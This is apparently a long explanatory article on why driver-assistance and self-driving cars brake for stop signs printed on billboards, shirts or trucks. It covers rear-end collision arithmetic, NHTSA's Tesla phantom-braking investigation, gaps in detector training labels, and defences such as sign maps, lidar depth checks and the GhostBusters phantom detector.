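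Clothing is the easiest clue to detect, but it is also one of the easiest to fake. Road workers normally wear bright vests with reflective strips, and officers on traffic duty often do, but so do cyclists and delivery workers. Vests are cheap, so Carr could have worn one. A missing vest is weaker evidence than a visible one, since an officer who has just arrived at a crash may be in a dark uniform.

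Posture is better evidence, because someone directing traffic usually faces the approaching cars, holds the sign out to one side and often raises the other hand. The sign also moves separately from the body, especially when the worker turns it from "stop" to "slow". A printed sign stays on the wearer's chest, bends with the fabric and disappears when the person turns round. Carr also faced the cars, so the car has to detect a hand on a handle, which takes up only a few pixels at braking distance.

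Size could also help the software tell a worker's paddle from a printed shirt. A paddle in the United States is normally at least 18 inches (45 cm) wide, while a print that fits across an adult's chest is unlikely to be wider than about 35 cm. At 30 m, the camera in the billboard example would show the paddle 30 pixels wide and the print 23. Lidar can measure the distance to the person, so the software could calculate the sign's real width. Height is the better measurement, because a paddle turned about 40 degrees away from the car would look as narrow as the print but just as tall as before. A size limit would not exclude a full-size copy carried by someone.

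The setting is the hardest thing to fake. Cones, a closed lane, work vehicles or a patrol car with its lights on make it plausible that someone is controlling traffic. Carr stood on an ordinary pavement, and nothing in the accounts suggests roadworks. But a worker may step out with a sign before any cones are out, and an officer may take over a junction because the traffic lights have just failed. A car that stopped only when it detected the complete scene would miss some real commands just when other drivers are also least prepared for them.

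These clues are most useful in combination. A person in a vest who stands beside cones and holds out a stop sign at arm's length is almost certainly directing traffic. A stop sign flat against the chest of someone in ordinary clothes, empty-handed and with no roadworks in sight, is almost certainly decoration, and the car could pass slowly while watching in case the person steps out.

Some people fall between these cases because they have no official role but have a good reason to stop traffic, such as a driver waving a jacket in front of a wreck just beyond a bend. The jacket has no legal force, but a car that ignored it for that reason might hit the wreck.

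## What unexpected braking does and how often it is known to happen

When a car stops for a stop sign on a shirt or a billboard, the driver behind may hit the car. The danger depends mainly on the speed, the gap between the cars and how soon someone corrects the mistake. Nobody knows how often these stops happen. The American regulator, NHTSA, investigated unexpected braking in Teslas for more than four years, but its published figures do not list the cases caused by signs separately.

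### How much room the driver behind needs

A car travelling at 35 mph (15.6 m/s) that brakes at 3 m/s² stops in 5.2 seconds and about 41 m. If a second car is following one second (15.6 m) behind at the same speed and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, it covers 23.5 m before it starts to brake. If it then brakes equally hard, it needs another 41 m to stop, which is about 8 m more than it has. It hits the first car 4.2 seconds after the first car starts to brake, while travelling about 10 mph faster.

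The reaction time is an assumption, and a driver who is looking elsewhere will take longer. At speed *v*, with a reaction time *r* and a gap of *h* seconds, the shortfall is *v*(*r* − *h*). The braking rate is not in this formula because both cars need the same distance to stop once they are braking. But it matters if the driver behind has to brake harder to make up for a late start. The table shows the braking rate that driver needs to avoid a collision at 35 mph, again with a 1.5-second reaction time.

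| Gap | Room left if both brake equally hard | Rate needed if the first car brakes at 2 m/s² | Rate needed at 3 m/s² | Rate needed at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 7.8 m too little | 2.3 m/s² | 3.7 m/s² | 7.3 m/s² |
| 1.5 seconds | None | 2.0 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |
| 2 seconds | 7.8 m to spare | 1.8 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 3.8 m/s² |

If a car makes a gentle false stop, a driver one second behind can avoid a collision by braking slightly harder. If the car in front brakes at 5 m/s², the driver behind must brake at 7.3 m/s², which is close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road and probably too much on a wet one.

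Some owners describe braking about this hard. The owner of a 2026 Model Y reported slowing from 75 to 50 mph in two seconds, or 5.6 m/s², in a complaint to the regulator copied on vindecoder.site (*NHTSA ODI #11673710*, 2025). Another owner, quoted in Vehicle Service Pros' *NHTSA requests Tesla response by June 20 on 'Phantom Braking'*, reported slowing from 80 to 69 mph in less than a second, which is at least 4.9 m/s², and said their head snapped forward. These are estimates by startled people, who may misjudge the time by a second or two, and neither owner blamed a sign.

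### What the accelerator can do

A supervising driver can usually end a false stop by pressing the accelerator. If the driver of the first car does so after 1.5 seconds of braking at 3 m/s², the car will have slowed by about 10 mph. If it then regains that speed at 2 m/s², it ends up 8.4 m behind where it would have been without the braking. A car following one second behind would still have about 7 m of room, even if its driver did nothing.

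If the driver waits three seconds, the car loses about 34 m, more than twice the original gap, and the driver behind has to brake. In this example, the driver can wait about two seconds before that happens.

A surprised driver uses much of that time noticing that the car is slowing, looking for a reason and moving a foot to the accelerator. Looking for a reason is sensible, because the car may have detected a child whom the driver missed, and accelerating would then be the worst response. Only drivers who already know that a billboard causes false stops can have a foot ready as they pass it.

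The speed lost to unexpected braking varies widely in owners' complaints. In vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11635926* (2025), a car lost about 10 mph on a bridge before its owner pressed the accelerator, within a second. Another owner's car slowed from about 65 to 30 mph in June 2024 before the owner could react, according to *2020 TESLA MODEL 3 Forward Collision Avoidance Problems*, a website's copy of NHTSA complaints. A robotaxi passenger cannot use the accelerator as the first owner did.

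Business Insider wrote in 2021 that it was "arguably safer" for Teslas to recognise too many stop signs than too few. That is probably true on an empty street, where a false stop delays the car by only a few seconds. In close traffic, a false stop and a missed sign can each cause a crash, and which tendency is safer depends on how often each error occurs.

### The federal investigation of Tesla, 2022 to 2026

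NHTSA opened its investigation of the 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y on 16 February 2022, covering an estimated 416,000 cars, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022). Owners had sent 354 complaints over nine months, mostly about sudden braking at highway speeds while adaptive cruise control or another assistance feature was on. No owner reported a crash or an injury.

By 4 May NHTSA had 758 reports, and it asked Tesla for the speeds, the deceleration and the "target detected" in each event (NHTSA, 2022). It also asked how Tesla had tested the system against shadows, glare and wrongly classified objects. The agency repeated the question about targets in July 2024, in *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (NHTSA, 2024), whose scope explicitly included Tesla's stop-sign feature. Tesla's answers could therefore show how many cars braked because the software had detected a stop sign.

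NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring anything of Tesla. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 695,000 cars and 1,182 complaints to the agency. After duplicates were removed, the complaints and Tesla's own records showed 25,900 incidents and no crashes, injuries or deaths. The form also counts 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers. If that count covers all the incidents, the affected cars had an average of about seven each.

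Complaints typically described a car slowing by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator, and NHTSA found that the cars neither left their lanes nor stopped completely. It judged that the gap to the vehicle behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision. This fits the calculation above, in which pressing the accelerator early leaves room to spare.

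The result is less reassuring about pictured stop signs. Weedman's car stopped completely at his billboard, whereas the typical complaint was about a car losing some speed on a fast road. NHTSA did not publish a breakdown of the 25,900 incidents by trigger, so false stops at signs could make up a small part of them or none. The agency also stated that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

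Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Two updates that Tesla released in early 2022 to address unexpected slowing may have worked, though some owners may have grown used to the problem and stopped reporting it. The count also leaves out newer cars. The investigation did not cover the 2026 Model Y that slowed from 75 to 50 mph, or another whose owner complained that it had stopped completely on a highway, throwing the dogs to the floor (vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11695656* (2025)).

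### Causes other than signs

Much unexpected braking has causes unrelated to traffic signs. In October 2021 Tesla recalled a test version of Full Self-Driving after an update made cars brake for no apparent reason. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s handling of braking bug in public self-driving test raises alarms* (2021), Tesla traced the fault to software that could calculate a negative speed for other vehicles. The company reported no crashes or injuries from the fault.

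Tesla had also begun removing radar from North American Model 3 and Model Y cars that May, leaving them to rely on cameras. NHTSA found that some of the complaint and field data matched the timing of this change. Cameras alone may have been less reliable with shadows and distant vehicles, but radar would not have helped much with a billboard.

Other makers have had similar trouble. Barrientos, in *NHTSA Probes Tesla Phantom Braking in 2021–2022 Models*, counts seven brands with recalls over false braking and names Nissan and Toyota. The article is from a gadget site and is a weak source for the details. It concerns automatic emergency braking, which reacts to apparent obstacles. A false emergency stop endangers the driver behind in the same way, but the recalls don't show how often those makers' cars respond to pictured stop signs.

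### Searching the complaints for billboards, trucks and shirts

None of the complaints examined can be tied to a pictured stop sign. The entries from February 2024 to January 2026 on the page about the 2020 Model 3 do not mention a stop sign on a billboard, truck or shirt as a reason for braking. Neither do the entries from August 2025 to March 2026 on vindecoder.site, which has 631 complaints about the 2021 Model 3. These entries are a small part of the complaints about two models and come from years after Weedman's case, so older complaints could still mention a pictured stop sign.

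A complete search would mean reading every narrative. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists the 1,182 complaints behind the Tesla investigation only by number. Searching the narratives for the word "sign" would not be enough, because it would also find complaints about other errors. The owner in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11463657* (2022), for example, complained of braking under bridges and freeway signs but thought the car had mistaken them for objects on the road.

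The official categories can mislead in the same way. *NHTSA Complaint #11452797* is filed under "signage/signal recognition", yet the car's owner described it stopping by itself while approaching a railway overpass at 55 mph. Whoever filed the complaint may have guessed the category. If the car did stop completely, the case is also an exception to NHTSA's general finding that the cars did not.

Other complaints describe braking that resembles a false stop at a sign but has no known cause. In November 2025 the owner of a 2020 Model 3 reported that the car had braked to a full stop on a clear road while driving itself. The owner of a 2018 Model 3 said the car braked suddenly at particular places, mostly on freeways (*NHTSA Complaint #11467581*). A billboard could be the cause, but so could an overpass, a regular shadow or a map error.

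An unexpected full stop does not prove that driver assistance was on. Vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11669845* (2025) describes a new Model Y that braked from about 40 mph to a standstill, and the driver behind nearly hit it. The owner said neither Autopilot nor Full Self-Driving was in use.

### Incident databases and repeated press stories

Public databases of AI failures make these cases easier to find, but the number of entries doesn't reliably show how many events occurred. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm or possible harm from AI, has two articles on NHTSA's 2022 letter. It files the Business Insider article under an incident in which a Tesla mistook the moon for a traffic light, although the article also covers Weedman's billboard and the Burger King sign. A count of incident titles would therefore miss the billboard and the Burger King sign, and a count of articles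 would include many events more than once.

The OECD's monitor classes the Burger King case as a hazard rather than an incident in *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign*, because the error could have caused harm but did not. The entry's AI-generated summary repeats the doubtful claim that the car stopped. The OECD's entry on the end of the Tesla investigation, *US Regulators Close Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation After AI Software Updates* (2026), is also an AI-generated summary, and NHTSA's own document covers the same news in more detail.

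Complaint sites also contain duplicates. The page on the 2020 Model 3 reports 206 complaints and 17 crashes, but lists one crash three times. In that crash, the car veered off the road into signs and other fixed objects, so it was not a case of unexpected braking.

### Why nobody can calculate a rate

The rate of false stops at pictured signs is unknown because there is no known count of these stops or of the times cars passed a pictured sign with the relevant feature on. Ten filmed false stops would mean a rate of 1 per cent if cars had passed pictured signs 1,000 times, but one in a million if they had passed them ten million times.

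NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles each car had driven with its assistance features on. The agency could use that figure to estimate unexpected braking per mile, but to estimate how often pictured signs cause it, the agency would also need to know how many of those signs the cars had passed. Some routes have none, while a commuter may pass the same school-bus poster twice a day.

The true number of false stops could be higher or lower than reports suggest. Owners share amusing videos of their cars stopping for billboards, but they don't film the thousands of billboards their cars pass normally. Publicity also affects formal complaints. By NHTSA's later count, complaints rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by the day it opened the investigation, and the agency noted that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the case and media reports. An article in the AI Incident Database gives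 an even sharper rise, from 34 complaints in 22 months to 107 in the next three. The braking may have become more common over that period, since Tesla had recently dropped radar, but the rise in complaints is not a reliable measure of how much.

Many false stops also go unrecognised. Weedman needed several drives to notice the billboard that triggered his car's braking, according to Futurism. The owner in *NHTSA Complaint #11535327* wrote that it was usually impossible to identify what had triggered the braking. A sign on a truck would probably be gone before the driver could look for it.

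Even a good count would soon be out of date, because Tesla changes its software several times a year. An average would also depend on which signs the researchers had included, because a car might stop every time at one billboard and never at any other.

A test fleet could at least put an upper limit on the rate of false stops. If cars running one version of the software passed 300 different pictured signs without a false stop, the true rate for similar signs would be below 1 per cent, at a 95 per cent confidence level. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000, the cars would have to pass about 30,000 signs without one. Tesla could collect such data from its customers' cars, but it has not published any.

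There is no documented case of a pictured stop sign causing a crash or an injury. This is weak evidence of safety, because an investigator of a rear-end collision might record that the car in front braked and never look at the billboards. Unexpected braking for other reasons has come close to causing a crash. In July 2025 the owner of a 2020 Model 3 complained that the car had braked hard in the middle of a freeway, apparently for the shadow of a bridge, and that the car behind had to swerve to avoid it.

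## Why detectors do not use the scene around a sign

A human driver can tell from what a stop sign is attached to, such as a billboard, a truck or a shirt, that it does not apply. The cars that stopped for such signs apparently did not use this information. Tesla and Waymo have not published how their software treats a sign's surroundings, but researchers have studied public detectors closely. Those detectors use some of the scene, mostly to recognise objects, but they have had little opportunity to learn that cars should not obey a stop sign on a billboard.

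### What the labels record

A detector learns its classes from images in which people have drawn boxes around objects and labelled them. COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that researchers often use to train and compare detectors, has 80 classes, including "stop sign". The label does not record whether a driver must obey the sign, so an annotator who boxes a stop sign on a poster gives it the same label as one at a junction. A detector that finds both is correct by COCO's standard.

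COCO was not made for driving, but driving datasets have similar gaps. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) points out that BDD100K, a large American dataset, does not separate working traffic lights from those a car should disregard. It records even less about signs. *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (Mishra and Lone, 2025) lists BDD100K's 343,777 signs as a single class with no further attributes, so the labels do not distinguish a stop sign from a speed limit sign.

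*CAR* (2021) adds more detailed labels to the Cityscapes collection of street scenes. Annotators can mark a traffic light as black, meaning disabled or not working. For a sign, they record the type, any value such as a speed, and whether it is electronic. An unlit traffic light on the back of a truck could therefore get a label indicating that a car should disregard it, while a stop sign on the same truck would be labeled "stop".

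In *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification*, Ertler, Mislej and colleagues (2019) asked annotators to label as "dummy" anything that "looks like a sign but isn't", such as a car sticker or a reflection. This should cover a stop sign printed on a truck and probably one on a billboard, though the paper does not list billboards as an example. The rule is less clear for a metal stop sign bolted to a tailgate, which is a real sign with no legal effect. The label also does not cover a genuine sign that faces a different road. The paper breaks down its 257,543 boxed signs by type but gives no number for dummies, so there may be too few for a network to learn much from them.

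Mishra and Lone label billboards in their set of Indian night-time images because recognition systems often confuse them with traffic signs. The "advertisement" class has 4,204 examples, about 30 per cent of all labelled objects. A detector that finds both billboards and stop signs would let later software check whether a stop sign lies inside a billboard. But none of these sets has a general label for what a sign is attached to, which is the information a car needs at a billboard, behind a truck or beside a person.

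Developers sometimes discard a sign's surroundings. Ertler and colleagues' system finds signs in the full image, then passes each one as a small crop to a second network that classifies it. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled more than a million sign images in 454 categories and cropped them to the sign. Cropped images are suitable for teaching a network to tell hundreds of signs apart, but the network cannot learn from them that a stop sign was part of an advertisement.

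### Why training gives a network little reason to look further

Training adjusts a network to make fewer errors on its training images. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 stop signs, and annotators have labelled 20 of them as pictures on billboards or vehicles, not working signs. A network that treats all 10,000 as working signs is already right 99.8 per cent of the time. To correct the 20 errors, it would have to learn how signs relate to the things they are attached to from only those 20 examples, and it might memorise the pictures instead. With labels like COCO's, it would gain nothing by learning the relation, because all 10,000 would be labelled "stop sign".

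The network could use the surroundings if they helped. *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2022) compares three designs. R-CNN, an early one, cuts each candidate object out of the photograph before analysing it, so it has no access to the rest of the photograph. Faster R-CNN analyses the whole photograph first, which mixes information from the surroundings with information from the object, and then cuts the candidate out of the result. YOLO, a family of fast detectors, analyses the whole photograph without cutting anything out.

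Kayhan and van Gemert tested the effect by building small networks of each kind and making composite images with a pullover or a shirt in one corner and other clothing in the other three. In one version, pullovers always appeared with the same three items and shirts with a different three.

| Surroundings in the test | Cut from the photograph | Cut after analysis | Nothing cut |
|---|---|---|---|
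| Black background | 87.9% | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| Always the same items for each class | 87.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Items swapped after training | 87.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

The two networks with access to the surroundings relied on them so heavily that swapping the items made almost every answer wrong, even though the pullover or shirt was still clearly visible. Real detectors are much larger and photographs are much less regular, so the effect on a road would be weaker. Still, the experiment suggests that networks readily learn from surroundings that predict the label, whereas in ordinary training images a billboard behind a stop sign does not predict a different label.

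### Experiments with hidden objects and changed backgrounds

Tests on real photographs show that detectors use a little of the image outside an object's bounding box. Kayhan and van Gemert blacked out everything around each object in COCO images and restored the surroundings step by step. Faster R-CNN and YOLO both did best with about 100 pixels restored on each side, and slightly worse with the full scene. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) reports that in 62 to 75 per cent of images, depending on the detector, the pixels sufficient for a detection included some outside the object's box.

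Detectors seem to rely very little on other objects in the scene to recognise stop signs. *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories* (2018) describes hiding one class of object at a time in COCO images and measuring the effect on detection of the others. Hiding people or trucks left Faster R-CNN with about 99 per cent of its accuracy on stop signs, and hiding cars left YOLO with 98 per cent. Hiding the stop signs themselves left Faster R-CNN with 57.5 per cent and YOLO with 33.9 per cent. These last figures are surprisingly high, but a mask cut to a sign's outline would leave an octagonal hole, which may have been enough for detection. The test could not cover billboards because COCO has no class for them.

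These results are compatible if the useful background pixels are mostly right beside the sign, where they help to show its outline. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) fits this reading. It reports that a detector misclassified some stop signs once the background was cropped away, and that a high-contrast background seemed to help. A billboard's pale panel provides that contrast at least as well as the sky.

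An unusual background can make a detector miss an object, but it only slightly lowers the confidence scores of the objects the detector finds. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) cut objects out of COCO photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, some typical for the object and some very unusual. Across five detectors, missed objects rose by 90 to 227 per cent, while false detections fell. In the least typical settings, the share of objects for which the detector produced any usable box fell by 22.5 per cent, but the scores of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3 per cent. The test covered 30 classes, including traffic lights, trucks and buses, but not stop signs. If the results hold for stop signs, a detector might miss some of those on billboards but would give nearly normal scores to the ones it found.

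The usual fix for such misses could make false stops more common. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained a YOLO detector with about 11,000 extra images in which they had changed an object's background, size, angle or position. The retrained detector missed 9 to 21 per cent fewer objects in ordinary photographs, depending on the kind of change. But this training rewards a network for finding an object regardless of where it is, so it could also make the network more likely to detect a stop sign on a billboard.

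At least one commercial device also fails to take a sign's setting into account. When Nassi and colleagues projected traffic signs onto the leaves of a tree, the Mobileye 630 PRO detected them as real signs.

Using context can also cause errors. Kayhan and van Gemert found that Faster R-CNN and YOLO could often still identify a traffic light when it was blacked out, presumably from its usual surroundings. A network that did the same with stop signs would be more likely to mistake an ambiguous shape at a junction, such as a red restaurant sign, for a stop sign.

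To tell that a stop sign is part of a billboard, a detector has to know how the two objects relate, and *The Elephant in the Room* (2018) notes that detectors do not commonly represent such relations explicitly. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) describes a separate check that can use relations between parts of the scene to catch stop signs that an attacker has altered so that a detector misclassifies them. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the check caught 54 per cent of 1,000 altered signs when it used these relations and 33 per cent when it did not. Those were real signs that the detector had failed to recognise, which is the opposite of the billboard problem, but the improvement shows that the scene contained useful information about stop signs.

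### How sure a car must be before it ignores a sign

Even a car that used the scene well would sometimes be right to brake for a sign that is probably a picture. Let *p* be the probability that a detected sign is a working stop sign, C_false the cost of a false stop, and C_miss the cost of driving past a working sign. Braking has an average cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, and driving on has an average cost of *p* × C_miss. Braking is therefore better when

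*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false stop, the car should brake whenever the chance that the sign is real exceeds a threshold of 1 per cent. The ratio depends on the road. A false stop is much more dangerous at highway speed with a truck close behind. If a miss is only nine times as harmful there, the threshold rises to 10 per cent.

This threshold differs from the detector's confidence threshold, because a good picture of a stop sign can score as highly as a real one. The car needs Bayes' rule to get from the score to *p*. For each new piece of evidence, it multiplies the current odds that the sign is working by the probability of that evidence with a working sign, divided by its probability with a picture.

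Suppose a fleet of cars passes 19,000 working stop signs and 1,000 pictures of stop signs. The detector accepts 95 per cent of the working signs and 90 per cent of the pictures. Only 0.1 per cent of the working signs appear inside the outline of a larger panel, compared with 50 per cent of the pictures. For 5 per cent of the working signs and 50 per cent of the pictures, the car can neither see a junction nor find one on its map. These numbers are invented for illustration, and the calculation treats the clues as independent of one another.

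| Signs that remain | Working | Pictures | Probability that a sign is working |
|---|---|---|---|
| All signs | 19,000 | 1,000 | 95% |
| Accepted by the detector | 18,050 | 900 | 95.3% |
| Also inside a larger panel | 18 | 450 | 3.9% |
| Also without a junction | 0.9 | 225 | 0.4% |

The detector's output hardly changes the probability that the sign is real, because the ratio is only 95 to 90. Raising its confidence threshold would not help much, since that would first remove small, faded or shaded signs, many of them real, while a crisp picture on a billboard would keep its high score. The panel lowers the odds by a factor of 500, but the car should still brake if its threshold for braking is a 1 per cent probability. The probability falls low enough for the car to drive on only when the missing junction is also taken into account.

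Evidence from outside the box has to favour a picture by a factor of about 2,000 to bring the probability that the sign is real below 1 per cent. A single clue is unlikely to be that strong. Weedman's billboard apparently had a right turn just beyond it, and that junction would have made the sign seem more likely to be real. With these numbers, a sign inside a panel and near a junction has a 7 per cent chance of being real. To rule it out, the car would need other evidence, such as the sign's size, calculated from how fast it grows in the image.

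A sensible policy may therefore lead to some false stops, but they are justified only if the car has taken the surroundings into account and is still uncertain. A car that relies on the detector alone would put the probability at 95 per cent and brake without treating the case as doubtful.

### Semantic anomalies and the Burger King sign

Elhafsi and colleagues call scenes like Weedman's billboard semantic anomalies, which are unusual combinations of things that are each familiar to the system. Stop signs and billboards both appear in ordinary driving images, so neither alone should confuse a detector, but together they can lead the car to do the wrong thing.

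The main argument is that such failures belong to the whole system rather than to any single component. The detector reports a stop sign, which is arguably correct, and the planning software stops for it, as it should for stop signs in general. The mistake appears only when the two are combined, because neither is designed to check whether this particular sign controls traffic. Checking the detector for errors will therefore not find the problem. Even a detector that measured its own uncertainty perfectly could report the pictured sign with full confidence.

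The researchers reproduced the failure in CARLA, a driving simulator, in 16 scenes with a stop sign on a billboard or poster. The simulated car used a YOLO detector trained on real photographs and a simple planner that stopped for every stop sign detected. It stopped in unsafe places, including on a freeway. This confirms that two components that work as designed can together produce a dangerous stop. However, the planner had no way to judge whether a sign applied to the car, so the result does not show that commercial cars lack this ability.

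Whether the detector is at fault also depends on what it was built to detect. If its makers had defined the class as "stop sign that this car must obey", a box around a billboard would be an ordinary detection error. Elhafsi and colleagues seem to accept this. They left scenes with anomalies out of their count of the detector's errors because it was ambiguous whether detecting a pictured stop sign should count as an error. Their argument is best understood as a warning about tests that score the detector alone.

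The Burger King case does not fit the argument, because the detector misidentified the sign and a restaurant sign beside a road is not unusual. The evidence needed to correct the mistake was inside the bounding box. If a better detector accepted 95 per cent of real stop signs but only one restaurant sign in 1,000, a detection would multiply the odds that the object was a real stop sign by 950, compared with 1.06 when the alternative is a good picture of a stop sign.

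Tests of a public detector suggest how such a mistake can arise. In *Effects of Real-Life Traffic Sign Alteration on YOLOv7* (2023), the detector seemed to treat red, octagonal objects as stop signs. Its confidence dropped sharply when the researchers removed the red. It stopped detecting the sign when imitation snow covered the upper part of the octagon, but not when the same amount covered the lower part. A detector that depends so heavily on colour and outline may give too little weight to lettering. Tesla's network may work differently.

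Although only one of the two cases involved a correct detection, checking the scene for a junction or a stop line might have prevented the Burger King error as well, because finding neither would have been evidence that the restaurant sign was not a stop sign.

Other cases fit the idea of a semantic anomaly to varying degrees. A stop sign printed on a truck is a clear example. Carr's shirt is a subtler one, because people with stop signs are common at roadworks and only the sign's position on his chest was unusual. A folded stop arm is not an anomaly, since every school bus in normal traffic has one. A monitor that checks only for unusual combinations could therefore fail to flag a needless stop beside a bus.

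### A real stop sign in front of a billboard

A car that learns to ignore stop signs on billboards may also ignore a real one standing in front of a billboard, as Torchinsky warned in Jalopnik. From the driver's seat, the real sign can appear entirely within the billboard's outline for much of the approach, with its post hidden by a hedge or a parked car. The label "stop sign inside a billboard" then fits both the real sign and a printed one.

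If the cars in the illustrative fleet ignored every stop sign that appeared inside a larger panel, they would avoid 450 false stops but drive past 18 working signs. If one miss does as much harm as 99 false stops, those 18 would do as much harm as nearly 1,800 false stops, about four times the number avoided. If the cars ignored such signs only where there was no junction, they would avoid 225 false stops and miss about one working sign, which is a clear gain. But that gain depends on how often real signs stand in front of billboards, and no one appears to have counted. If one in 300 did, instead of the assumed one in 1,000, even the rule limited to places without a junction would do more harm than good.

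The software must also judge correctly whether there is a billboard. In one of Elhafsi and colleagues' simulated scenes, a detector that describes objects in words labelled a real stop sign "image of a stop sign on a billboard", although the scene had no billboard. They describe this as a common error and suspect that the lighting made the background look flat. The simulator's graphics also differed from the detector's training photographs, so the error may be rarer on real roads. In their experiment the label went to a monitoring system, where the worst result was a false alarm. A car that used the same label to cancel its stops could drive through a junction without slowing.

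## Methods for telling a working stop sign from a picture of one

In the earlier illustration, a car could safely ignore a detected stop sign only if evidence from outside the detector's box favoured a picture by a factor of about 2,000. Maps, distance measurements, the scene around the sign and a second system that detects unusual scenes could each supply some of that evidence. Researchers have tested few of these methods on pictured stop signs, and mostly in simulation, so their value on a real road often has to be inferred.

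### Maps of known signs

A car could check each stop sign it detects against a map that recorded every real stop sign's position and the direction it faces. Neither the Burger King sign nor Weedman's billboard should be on such a map, so the car could reject both without examining them further. The direction matters because a billboard may stand near a junction where a real stop sign faces the side road.

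The check works only if the map is nearly complete. In the illustration, the detector accepted about 20 working signs for every picture. If the map omits 1 per cent of working signs, a detected sign that is missing from the map still has a 17 per cent chance of being real. If it omits 0.1 per cent, the chance is 2 per cent. The car could drive on only if the chance were below 1 per cent, so the map can omit no more than about one working sign in 2,000.

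New signs make that standard hard to maintain. If 2 per cent of the stop signs in an area were new each year, the company would have to add each one to its map within about nine days on average, even if the map were otherwise perfect. A robotaxi operator might manage this, because it chooses where its cars drive and they pass the same junctions every day. It is much harder for a company that sells cars people can drive anywhere, and Tesla already warns that its map data omits some stop signs.

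No map can show in advance where a road worker will hold up a paddle or a school bus will extend its stop arm. A car that relied on the map would therefore need an exception for signs held by people or attached to vehicles. That exception could also make the car stop for Carr's shirt and the stop signs on trucks.

A carmaker could instead map the false stops. If many drivers press the accelerator after their cars brake at the same spot, the company could mark that spot and have its cars ignore the sign there. This would suit a permanent billboard like Weedman's, where the car braked repeatedly. But some cars would have to brake by mistake first, and the map would not help with a truck or a half-second advertisement. If the highway agency later put up a real stop sign at a marked spot, the cars would ignore that too until someone corrected the map.

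### Depth, surface and reflectivity

A car can use lidar to tell a real stop sign from a printed one by checking whether the distance changes at the sign's edge. A sign on a post usually has open space behind it, so the measured distance jumps just past the rim, while a printed sign is at the same distance as the billboard around it. This test could identify even a life-size picture, which a car cannot reject by its size. Checking whether the sign is flat does not help, because a real one is flat too.

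The lidar test works only if enough beams hit the sign. If the beams are 0.1 degrees apart, about seven fit across a 75 cm sign at 61 m, the distance a car needs for a gentle stop from 35 mph. From 65 mph the car needs 210 m, and at that distance only about two beams fit. The test would also reject a stop sign fixed flat against another surface, which is correct for a metal sign bolted to a tailgate but wrong for a working sign on a gate or wall.

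A car without lidar can look for the same gap by comparing how fast the sign and its background grow in the camera image. The difference in growth rate can be too small to measure, as in the earlier example of a billboard 5 m behind a real sign.

The coating that makes real traffic signs bright in headlights also gives an unusually strong lidar return, which is another clue that a sign is real. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the chip company Qualcomm that combines cameras and lidar to find signs up to 200 m away. The system uses the strength of the return to distinguish the front of a sign from its uncoated back. With lidar added, 83 per cent of the signs it labelled as backs really were backs, up from 81 per cent.

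An ordinary poster or shirt should also give a weak return, so the same measurement could help a car reject them. Lazar and colleagues did not test this, and the small gain for the backs of signs suggests it would be one clue among several. It would not help a car reject a real stop sign on a truck. A worn or dirty working sign might also return too little light and be mistaken for a poster.

Lidar is least helpful at long range, where a fast car most needs it. Lazar and colleagues found that an alignment error of less than a degree between the camera and the lidar could stop the distance measurements from lining up with the sign in the image. At 100 m, an error of half a degree shifts the measurements by 87 cm, more than the width of an ordinary stop sign, so the lidar could measure whatever is beside the sign instead. When they used lidar to locate signs in three dimensions, the detector's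 average precision, an overall score with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.68 within 50 m to 0.20 between 150 and 200 m.

### The Ben-Gurion group's four checks

Nassi and colleagues, who stopped a Tesla with a McDonald's advertisement, also built a detector as a defence. They compared hundreds of projected or displayed images, which they call phantoms, with real objects and listed seven features that could distinguish the two: size, viewing angle, focus, context, surface, lighting and depth. A first version of the detector, published in January 2020, used context, surface and reflected light. They had added depth by November, when they published their paper on split-second phantoms.

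The final version, called GhostBusters, uses only camera images. After an ordinary detector finds a sign, four small neural networks each evaluate one feature, and the system combines their results. The group preferred this to one large network because a single network might depend on a few features of the training images and then fail on new kinds of phantom.

The group reports that GhostBusters caught 99.4 per cent of phantoms at a setting where it rejected no real signs. Phantoms had fooled seven different sign detectors between 81.2 and 99.7 per cent of the time, and GhostBusters cut this to 0.01 per cent. The 99.4 and 0.01 per cent figures probably come from different settings, because missing 0.6 per cent of phantoms would leave a success rate of about half a per cent. A stricter setting that catches more phantoms may also reject some real signs.

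A test in which the check rejects no real signs is also weak evidence of its safety unless the test is large. A perfect result on 1,000 real signs would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.3 per cent. At that rate, the illustrative fleet would ignore about 54 of the 18,050 working signs its detector accepted. If a miss counts as 99 times as harmful as a false stop, those misses would do about six times as much harm as avoiding all 900 false stops would prevent. To show that the check did more good than harm, the researchers would need a perfect result on roughly 6,000 real signs.

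The larger doubt is whether the method would work on printed pictures. The group designed it for images from projectors and screens, and a poster lacks some of the features that expose those images. The table shows what each check could be expected to find, inferred from what the check examines rather than from tests.

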